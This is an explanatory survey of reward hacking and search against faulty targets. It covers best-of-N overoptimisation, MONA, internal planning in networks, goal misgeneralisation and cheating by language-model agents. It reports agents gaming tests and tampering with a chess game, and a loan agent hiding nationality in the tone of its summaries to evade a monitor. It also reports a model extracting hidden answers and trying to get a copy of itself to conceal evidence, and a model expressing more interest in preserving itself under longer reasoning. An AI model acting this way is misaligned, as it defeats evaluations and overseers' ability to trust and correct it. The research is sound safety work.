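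In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, the researchers made the target wrong about the top 5%. Once N reached about 50, tuned soft selection achieved a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, in some cases with 25% label noise. When true reward rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. When the target was misleading from the start, the best setting was the default policy.

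HedgeTune needs true scores, which Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting once from a stronger but slower judge. A designer with the resources to get such scores could also use those resources to improve the target, which worked better in the robot arm experiments than any change to the weights.

### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what any selection method can guarantee when the designer knows only the target's mean squared error ε² over the default policy's answers. The guarantee depends on *coverage*, which measures how well the default policy covers a better policy π*:

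$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{p_0(y)}\right]=1+\chi^2(\pi^*\|\,p_0)$$

They prove that every selection method falls short of π* by at least ¼√(Cε²) in some cases. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the typical error ε is 0.05, and π* draws only from the good answers, which make up 1% of the default policy's output. Then C is 100, and the unavoidable shortfall can be 0.125.

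Best-of-N can match the best possible guarantee if N is well chosen and no answer is much rarer under the default policy than under π*. If the ratio of these two probabilities is small only on average, best-of-N can do worse than the best method. Best-of-N also gets worse once N is too large. Rare answers can account for nearly all of the error, so the largest error the search is likely to find can grow with √N, as in Bakshi and Bose's bound.

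Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that rejects some of the sampled answers so that its final choice follows a chi-squared penalty. They prove that its guarantee is the best possible up to constants and that its performance does not degrade as N, the number of samples, grows. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, best-of-N improved and then declined as the number of samples grew, while the new method levelled off.

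A penalty on distance treats all unusual answers alike, including good ones. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) note that the chi-squared method rarely beats best-of-N with a well-tuned N. They instead lower the score of each suspicious answer. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtract a multiple of the network's prediction error from the reward, since a large error means the answer is probably unlike the typical ones.

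The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, with up to N = 512 answers per question. The prediction network was trained only on answers to GSM8K questions. The table shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
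| Reward minus prediction error | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Prediction error alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K at N = 512, the penalty improved accuracy by 9.6 points. The paper's headline figure, a 15.5% improvement, compares the new method's peak accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512.

On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best. The penalty may therefore help largely by steering the search back to typical answers. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also lacked the required format. Yu and colleagues say that their method favours familiar formats, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better reasoning rather than formatting.

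Larger prediction networks predicted the reward model's features more accurately but led to worse answers being selected, because they could also predict the features of unusual answers. The penalty was much less useful when the prediction network predicted a random network's features instead of the reward model's.

### Scorers that give exact answers

A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid, so a search that samples attempts until the checker accepts one will return a valid proof, however many attempts it needs. If one attempt in 1,000 is valid, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include a valid one. The designer must still ensure that the formal statement matches what people meant, but sampling more proofs of the right statement can't make the result less valid.

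*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports sampling 10,000 answers to each of a set of maths problems. For many problems, only a small fraction of the answers were correct, so a majority vote can easily miss the correct ones. Software is usually checked automatically with unit tests, which run a program on selected inputs. According to the same paper, these tests are less thorough than proof checkers and may pass wrong code or reject correct code.

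Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that wrong programs that pass put a ceiling on what repeated sampling can achieve. Suppose a model writes a correct program with probability c, correct programs always pass, and wrong ones pass with probability f. If it draws until something passes, the result is correct with probability

$$\frac{c}{c+(1-c)f}$$

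This expression doesn't depend on the number of attempts allowed. With f at 5%, a model that is right half the time reaches 95%, but one that is right 5% of the time reaches only 51%. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that no amount of resampling lets a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. In their tests, the best number of attempts was often below 10 when a wrong program did more harm than no program.

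This ceiling differs from the decline that a faulty reward model can cause. A pass-or-fail test scores all passing programs equally, so the search does not favor the strangest one. A reward model ranks every answer, and a larger sample creates more chances for a bad answer to rank first.

### Searching step by step

Best-of-N compares finished answers. A language model can also search while it reasons, by scoring partial solutions and continuing only the promising ones. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) distinguish reward models that score a whole answer from *process reward models*, which score each step. They also note that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so a reward model must score many texts unlike any in its training data.

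*Beam search* of width k keeps k partial solutions at a time. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which each partial solution produces k possible next steps and a scorer picks the best k of the k² candidates. A good line of reasoning has to survive every round. If it has a 95% chance of surviving each round, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten.

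Dalal and colleagues derive a limit on the width from the scorer's noise. Suppose n candidates include one right one, whose true quality is higher than the others' by Δ. The scorer adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each. The best score among the n − 1 wrong candidates is then too high by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$ on average, while the right candidate's score is correct on average. The inflated score catches up with the right candidate's when this error equals Δ, which gives

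$$\hat n=1+e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2},\qquad \hat k=\big\lfloor\sqrt{\hat n}\,\big\rfloor$$

| Quality gap divided by noise, Δ/σ | Largest useful pool, n̂ | Largest useful width, k̂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16.1 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

Improving the scorer therefore expands the useful amount of search very quickly. But the limit only marks where the best wrong candidate is expected to outscore the right one, and search can still be useful beyond it. When Δ/σ is 0.5, the formula allows no search, yet the right candidate scores highest out of four about 39% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. Dalal and colleagues call the limit conservative. They also say they expect wider search beyond it to do harm, but that doesn't follow from their model. With equal, independent normal noise, picking the highest score always beats picking at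 random. Search can make answers worse only if the scorer's errors depend on the quality of the step.

The experiment used two scorers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. The first was *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The search preferred text that its own model predicted well. The second was a process reward model trained on maths. The table shows accuracy without selection and with a beam of width 4.

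| Model | Perplexity, k = 1 | Perplexity, k = 4 | Process reward, k = 1 | Process reward, k = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The choice of scorer clearly mattered more than the width. The evidence that perplexity did harm is weaker. If we treat the runs as independent, the drops for Llama and Mistral are only about 1.5 and 1.2 times their standard errors, while the gains from the process reward model are about twice their standard errors.

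The researchers didn't measure Δ or σ, so the results fit the general idea but don't test the formula quantitatively. They also didn't find a width at which the process reward model stopped helping, because one subject at width 4 took about a week on a single graphics processor. They suggest treating a small score gap between the top two candidates as a warning sign. In biology, 44% of perplexity-based choices had a gap below 0.1, and in one case the search dropped the right answer because of a gap of 0.009.

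A process reward model doesn't always make tree search worthwhile. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several searches on 23 sets of maths problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its matching process reward model. Best-of-8 got 72.7% right, beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated many more tokens. Greedy best-first search, which always continues the highest-scoring partial solution and stops at the first finished one, got only 46.0% right.

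At least one of eight sampled answers was right 79.8% of the time, so the scorer often failed to identify a correct solution. The scores were least reliable early in a solution. Their correlation with a correct final answer was about 0.5 near the end but 0.37 ten steps earlier. The best-ranked tree search used only the scores of finished solutions. When the search always took the highest-scoring next step, choosing from 20 candidates instead of 6 didn't improve accuracy. Cinquin and colleagues also found weaker correlations on problems unlike those in the reward model's training data.

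Saturated scores are another problem. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) reports that its process reward model gave mostly near-binary scores, so its tree search could filter out clearly bad steps but couldn't rank the good ones precisely. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) proposes treating the scores as uncertain and choosing steps that hold up under plausible errors, which applies the pessimistic idea to every step instead of only to the finished answer.

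### Search over robot actions

The language-model experiments mostly measure the quality of answers. A drop in maths accuracy from 79% to 72% under search is no evidence that the search would select harmful actions. Poor selection is more closely linked to harm in robots, where a badly chosen action can make the robot hit something.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-N on a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model, π₀.₅, draws up to 75 short action sequences. A simulator predicts the result of each over five control steps and scores it, giving equal weight to task progress and safety. The robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence and then chooses again. The 60 simulated task cases include obstacles and human hands that the robot must not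 touch.

The researchers added controlled errors only to the scoring simulator. One version added noise of about 10 cm to the predicted object positions, and two others made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. The table gives the share of runs that finished the task safely, followed by the share with a safety violation. For each error, the last column uses the soft-selection temperature that the researchers highlight from the four they tried.

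| Scoring simulator | Best-of-75 | Soft selection from 75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No selection | 43.8%, 10.3% | – |
| Accurate | 49.8%, 4.5% | – |
| Noisy positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% |

Averaged over all tasks, even the faulty simulators didn't make the robot worse than its default policy, but they removed much of the safety gain that accurate scoring provided.

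A larger search did harm on some tasks. When the arm was too strong in the simulator, safe completion on the hardest tasks involving human hands fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, so they don't show how common the problem is. When they included more runs, safe completion on the hand tasks still fell, from 77% to 64%, but a similar decline on an obstacle task became weaker.

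They also counted unsafe actions that the simulator had predicted were safe. With the arm too weak, these choices rose from 17 at N = 5 to 50 at N = 75, and with the arm too strong they rose from 16 to 42. A filter that rejects every action with a predicted violation would have caught none of them. With noisy positions, such a filter let through 95 unsafe choices at N = 5 and 161 at N = 75. Part of that increase may be because the N = 5 count leaves out 268 decisions where none of the five candidates looked safe.

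Soft selection brought only a modest gain. Each figure comes from 600 runs, so a difference of 4 points in safe completion is about 1.5 standard errors if the runs are independent. The researchers also compared the temperatures on the same tasks, and the best of four noisy results tends to look better than it is. Soft selection with a faulty simulator scored slightly higher than best-of-75 with the accurate one. This could be chance, but the accurate simulator also simulates only five steps ahead, so its score is an imperfect target.

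Khattar and colleagues also tried changing the weights on safety and progress. On the hardest tasks involving human hands, when the simulated arm was too strong, new weights raised safe completion under soft selection from 68% to 86%. Across all the test tasks, new weights improved results slightly when the simulated arm was too strong and worsened them when it was too weak. With noisy positions, the fitting procedure set the weight on safety to zero. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%.

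## When training builds lookahead into the policy itself

In most of the experiments so far, switching off the planner restores the default policy. That stops working once developers train the policy on the planner's choices, or on rewards that arrive long after an action. The policy can then make the planner's mistakes even when no search is running, and keeping a new planner close to that policy gives much less protection.

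### Training on a planner's choices

In each round of AlphaZero's training, tree search improves on the network's move probabilities, and training then moves those probabilities towards the search's visit frequencies. The next search starts from the updated network. In Go, where the target is sound, small improvements accumulate over many rounds into superhuman play.

It would also turn small overrides into large ones. In the camera robot example at depth 7, covering leads cleaning by 1 point. Suppose the prior on covering is 0.001, the penalty weight is 1, the network copies each search result exactly, and the scores don't change. Under the softmax rule, each round multiplies the odds of covering by e, about 2.7. Under the AlphaZero form, each round replaces the probability of covering with its square root.

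| Rounds of search and training | Probability of covering, softmax | Probability of covering, AlphaZero form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 18% |
| 4 | 5% | 65% |
| 7 | 52% | 95% |
| 10 | 96% | 99% |

Under the softmax rule, n rounds at temperature λ have the same effect as one round at λ/n. A penalty for leaving the latest policy therefore limits only how fast the policy changes. To limit the total change, the designer has to keep a copy of the original policy and penalize distance from that copy instead.

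Training can teach a network much of what a search would find. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict how Stockfish, a conventional search program, evaluates moves. The network picks the move with the best predicted evaluation without examining later positions. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, though it did not fully match Stockfish. If Stockfish had been searching for a faulty target, the network would have learned to prefer moves that served that target.

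### Rewarding distant consequences

Reinforcement learning can produce far-sighted behaviour without a planner, because the search happens across training episodes. Ordinary training reinforces each action according to the rewards that follow it later in the episode. Suppose the camera robot happens to cover its camera in the first three steps. Those steps earn nothing themselves, but the episode totals 34 instead of 20, so training makes all three more likely. The robot doesn't need a model of the camera. It only has to try the sequence by chance, which an almost benign policy might do once in a thousand episodes.

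*MONA*, by Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to remove this incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training credits each action only with its immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval score $r^A$, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with what comes later:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\big]$$

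The overseer gives this estimate without seeing how the action turns out. For the camera robot, cleaning earns 1 now and covering earns 0, so the robot cleans unless the overseer rates covering more than a point higher than cleaning. The overseer can prevent the exploit without recognising it, as long as the first steps towards it don't look better than ordinary work.

Approval also allows useful investments. If a new brush would double the robot's cleaning speed after three steps of fitting, an overseer who understands this can add more than 1 point to each fitting step. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but training encourages only the parts that make sense to the overseer.

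The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the agent can get an undeserved return only by combining at least two steps. The researchers use a causal diagram of the training objective to prove that the agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. It still has an incentive to make its current action look good.

They also prove that if the approval score is the value of an expert's policy, the trained agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. Like the rollout guarantee, this covers only the observed reward. If the approval score were the best achievable future reward, the agent would maximize the observed reward, including through exploits. The method's safety comes from the difference between the overseer's judgement and a perfect forecast of the target.

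### What MONA did in three environments

The first environment has two steps. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes code to solve it. The code reward is the fraction of the agent's own tests that the code passes, minus 0.002 per character of code. Another copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness, and this score has a tenth of the weight of the code reward. The agent can exploit this by writing correct tests that are trivially easy to pass. The researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

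After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that typically wrote the same easy test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later it learned to write code that returned a constant. The code passed the agent's own tests but did badly on good tests that the researchers held back. When trained using MONA with the same rewards, the agent scored lower on its own tests and higher on the held-back ones, and its code for the sorting problem sorted the list. The researchers ran each method ten times.

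It isn't obvious why the MONA agent wrote good tests, since easy tests can also be correct. When Filan (2025) asked co-author David Lindner about this in a podcast interview, Lindner thought the scoring model probably favoured thorough tests a little, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA removed the reward for easy tests, but the scorer may have pushed the agent towards good ones. The comparison with ordinary training is still fair, because both used the same scorer.

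The agents also sometimes found a one-step exploit, writing code that listed the expected answer for each test. MONA does not prevent this, but the penalty for long code kept it from increasing their reward.

In the second environment, the agent summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it based only on the summary. The researchers made up the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and matched the sign of income minus expenses 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any hint of nationality in the summary. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

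Ordinary training produced nearly perfect decisions, while monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For one Welsh applicant with an income of \$61,468 and expenses of \$61,113, it praised a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". Changing the nationality greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but didn't affect the MONA agent's, which stayed close to the 70% that is possible without nationality.

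The monitor did not cause the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a bonus, and the agent still hid it. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study of a similar loan task with a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, found the same behavior without any monitor. After training, about 99.5% of decisions followed nationality, but the model never gave it as a reason. When the researchers swapped the nationality and kept the written reasoning fixed, about 85% of decisions stayed the same, so most of the bias passed through the tone of the reasoning. That study used a single step and doesn't test MONA.

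The loan exploit was not fully multi-step at first. Early in ordinary training, an untrained copy of the model could also make the right decision from the slanted summaries. The agent only later developed a code that it read better than the untrained copy did.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, puts Armstrong's block-pushing robot on a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes. The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The exploit is again to block the camera and then push in both boxes instead of one. The next table shows how often two neural-network policies used the exploit or pushed in only one box after training. The figures come from Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which uses data the original team released.

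| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Intended behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also worked when the policy started out exploiting the camera every time. The policy unlearned the exploit in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. This suggests the method changes what training rewards, rather than merely keeping the agent from discovering the exploit.

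### Varying the optimisation horizon

In the grid world, the researchers also trained the agent on the rewards of the next M steps, with the approval score as the leaf value. With ideal approval, a horizon of one step was enough for the intended behaviour, and longer horizons made blocking the camera more common. When the researchers added noise to the approval score, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well at some intermediate horizon without blocking the camera.

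With no approval score, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it exploited the camera less than with very noisy approval, so very noisy approval from an overseer can be worse than none. In another version, blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes. The more boxes it took, the longer the horizon could be before the exploit appeared. A designer won't usually know how long the shortest exploit is, so the researchers recommend a cautious guess.

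They warn that a longer horizon doesn't always raise the return. In their example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. These returns result if the rewards are 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other. The first agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the first path, while the second compares −9 with 9 and takes the second path.

A short-horizon agent can also set up an exploit by accident, if the set-up scores well for some other reason, and then needs only a short horizon to finish. The camera robot at depth 5 did this after one accidental covering step. The researchers therefore don't guarantee that MONA rules out any class of exploits. They consider finding an exploit by accident much less dangerous than searching for one, which is plausible when exploits are long and rare. This is less reassuring for a fault like the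 camera's, which an agent can exploit after a few unlucky steps.

### Where the approval comes from

The method fails if the approval score depends on real outcomes. In one loan experiment, the researchers had an untrained copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used that decision as the approval score. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would use nationality without being told to. Each step was still optimised on its own, but the score now included the target's later reward. A depth limit failed to protect the camera robot for the same reason when the leaf value came from the faulty target.

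Forecasts can also bring outcomes into the approval score. The researchers imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how well each summary will do. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it works. Filan's example is an agent that sets up another optimiser, such as a company, which an overseer can see will meet its stated goal without seeing how. Lindner agreed that this lets the outcome leak into the score and said the team had no general solution.

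Filan concluded that an overseer is dangerous only if it foresees the high reward without understanding the trick that produces it. Lindner thought this combination unlikely with a human overseer. It seems more likely with a learned one, since training a model to predict success doesn't specifically train it to represent how the success comes about.

Heath tried learned approval in Camera Dropbox. Two simple classifiers predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to the exploit, and the difference between their predictions was the approval score. The best run never exploited the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to exploit anything, so this is weak evidence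 that learned approval is safe.

MONA also has a drawback when the reward is sound. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which surprised the experts and turned out to be excellent. The researchers think an agent trained with MONA would have found it hard or impossible to learn such a move. Filan, who follows computer Go, is less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur player and measuring how far it surpasses that player. For current systems, the researchers recommend better monitoring instead of MONA.

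MONA limits what training rewards, but it doesn't determine how the network chooses its actions. The MONA post points out that a model trained to predict one word at a time can still write whole paragraphs by imitating people who plan. It also acknowledges that an agent might reason about its own goals and commit its future selves to pursuing them, even though training doesn't reward this.

### Evidence of lookahead inside networks

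Researchers usually look for internal planning with two tools. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information, such as a future move, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. In an *intervention*, researchers change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes too.

Erik Jenner and colleagues used both in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, without its tree search. They picked puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. For each puzzle, they took activations from a slightly altered position and copied them into the network one square at a time. Replacing the activations on the square where the player's *next* move would land, after the opponent's reply,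 had an unusually large effect on the choice of the current move. Some parts of the network carried information from that square back to the square of the current move. A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

This is good evidence that the network uses a likely continuation when it picks a move. But the puzzles have one clearly best line, so the result doesn't show that the network compares many lines the way a planner does. Diogo Cruz extended the work in 2025 and found signs that the network holds information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about alternative lines, but the effects varied widely between positions.

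The evidence from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban is more detailed. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network on it using ordinary reinforcement learning, with no built-in search or model of the game. The network solved more puzzles when they gave it extra steps of computation before it moved. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* (2024). They found that in hard positions the network sometimes walks in circles, which gives it more time to compute. Using probes, they could predict the network's future actions from its internal state, and changing that state along a probe's direction changed what the network did next.

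In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied how the plan forms. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The predictions formed connected routes, which the network extended and corrected over successive steps of computation. Writing a different route into the activations could make the agent follow it. The routes grew from the boxes and the goal squares at the same time, which resembles bidirectional search. The agent's ability to benefit from extra computation appeared at the same stage of training as the plans.

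In a second 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues traced part of the mechanism in the network's weights. Certain channels store the direction in which a box will move from each square, and the connections between them encode how each push changes the box's position, which amounts to part of a dynamics model. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

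These studies explain how the network builds a route, but they provide much less evidence about what it would plan toward if its target were wrong. The reward was sound in both chess and Sokoban, and the Sokoban network receives the goal squares in its input. A network with the same planning machinery might use it to pursue anything that coincided with the goals in training. The probes also did not find a separate score that a designer could read and compare with the true objective.

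For language models, the best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model a line ending in "grab it" and asked it to complete the rhyming couplet. Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line leading up to that word, even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

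The model therefore picks a destination and chooses earlier words to reach it. But the lookahead covers a single line of verse, and the experiment doesn't show the model predicting what its words will do in the world. Anthropic also reported that its method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Jatin Nainani and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, on the same kind of couplet. They found that it improvised, choosing its rhyme only when it reached the rhyming word. When writing short programs, it planned in some cases and improvised in similar ones. One clear example of planning is therefore weak evidence that other models plan, or even that the same model plans on another task.

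### Whether training favours internal search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out the main argument that training builds lookahead into a policy. A table of good responses has to cover every situation separately, whereas a short search procedure can work out a response to a new one. If training favours simple solutions that work in varied situations, it should therefore favour search. They also gave reasons why it might not. Search takes many steps of computation, and a network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a few for each output. With enough training on similar situations, stored responses can also work just as well with less computation.

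The Sokoban results show that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce something close to search even when the designer doesn't specify it. The conditions favoured this result, because Sokoban rewards planning and the network's architecture repeats its computation before each move. Language models that reason in writing before they answer can also repeat their computation, but the evidence about their behaviour is separate.

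Another disagreement is whether a network needs internal search to pursue the wrong thing competently. In one thought experiment, a lunar lander whose landing pads were always red in training follows a list of rules, such as firing one thruster harder when red ground lies to the left, and never compares plans. On a moon with blue pads and a red crater, it steers skilfully into the crater.

Trained agents have made similar mistakes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles. The reward in training had been correct, but the agent had learned the wrong goal. The experiment could show this without establishing whether the agent planned internally.

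Those who emphasise search reply that such agents are too limited to be a serious danger, and that capabilities robust enough to do great harm probably require optimisation. They add that evolution produced humans, who search over actions, rather than bundles of reflexes. The other side answers that a list of rules could call on powerful subroutines, some of which search, while the fault lies in the rule that chooses between them. One could describe such an agent as a planner whose target changes with the situation. The dispute is then partly about words, but it matters for inspection, because someone using a tool built to find one fixed target might find nothing in the red-seeking lander and judge it safe.

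The two kinds of failure also respond differently to extra computation. A lander that only follows rules steers for the crater however long it runs, but an agent that searches internally for a wrong target can find worse plans when it has more time, as the camera robot did at depth 7. Developers could test for this without reading a network's internals by giving an agent extra steps of computation, as the Sokoban researchers did, and checking whether the true return falls while the target score rises.

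## Tests and incidents with reasoning language-model agents

Developers can easily give a language-model agent more computation by letting it reason in writing for longer before it acts, but identifying the target that reasoning serves is much harder. These agents run no explicit planner with a known target, and the reward developers used in training isn't necessarily the goal the agent learned. An agent that departs from its instructions may have learned a wrong goal, but it may also be confused, or a faulty set-up may have left it no permitted way to succeed. Tests and incidents with these agents are therefore only indirect evidence about search aimed at a wrong target.

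### Cheating in tests

In early 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told language-model agents to beat a strong chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before they act, often tried to tamper with the game instead of playing it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which aren't reasoning models, did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. The reasoning models were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show that the longer reasoning caused the cheating.

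By 2026, cheating was making it hard to measure what models can do. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the time-horizon estimate depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts.

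| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. If passing the automatic check is the target and solving the task as intended is the true objective, the first and last rows show how far the two can diverge. They don't show how much the cheating reduced true performance, because the model might otherwise have solved some of the tasks honestly. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

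Later models vary widely in how often they exploit gaps in scoring. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, measured this across 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large between models of about the same age probably come from training, so the chess result may not mean that better reasoning brings more cheating.

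A low rate of detected cheating doesn't by itself show whether a model cheats less or hides it better. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved and by OpenAI's reporting of it, because this suggests that OpenAI would also have caught more serious tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

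### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Extra reasoning can also reduce accuracy when there is no wrong target to pursue. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that name two objects, include up to five irrelevant mathematical statements, and ask how many objects there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer.

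With five distractions, DeepSeek R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. Accuracy didn't drop this way when the researchers set a reasoning budget instead of letting R1 choose how long to reason, so confusion may have caused the long reasoning rather than resulted from it. Longer reasoning didn't cause a similar drop on standard arithmetic problems, so these results show only that it can reduce accuracy.

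The counting task doesn't reward wrong answers. In their written reasoning, the models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, which is a bad habit rather than a competing goal. The experiment also measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether the models scored higher on some other target.

Another result from the same study is closer to the concern about wrong goals. On questions about AI risk, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in preserving itself when it reasoned for longer, while other models showed different patterns. But a model's answers may not predict how it acts as an agent, and all the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

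### The Hugging Face incident

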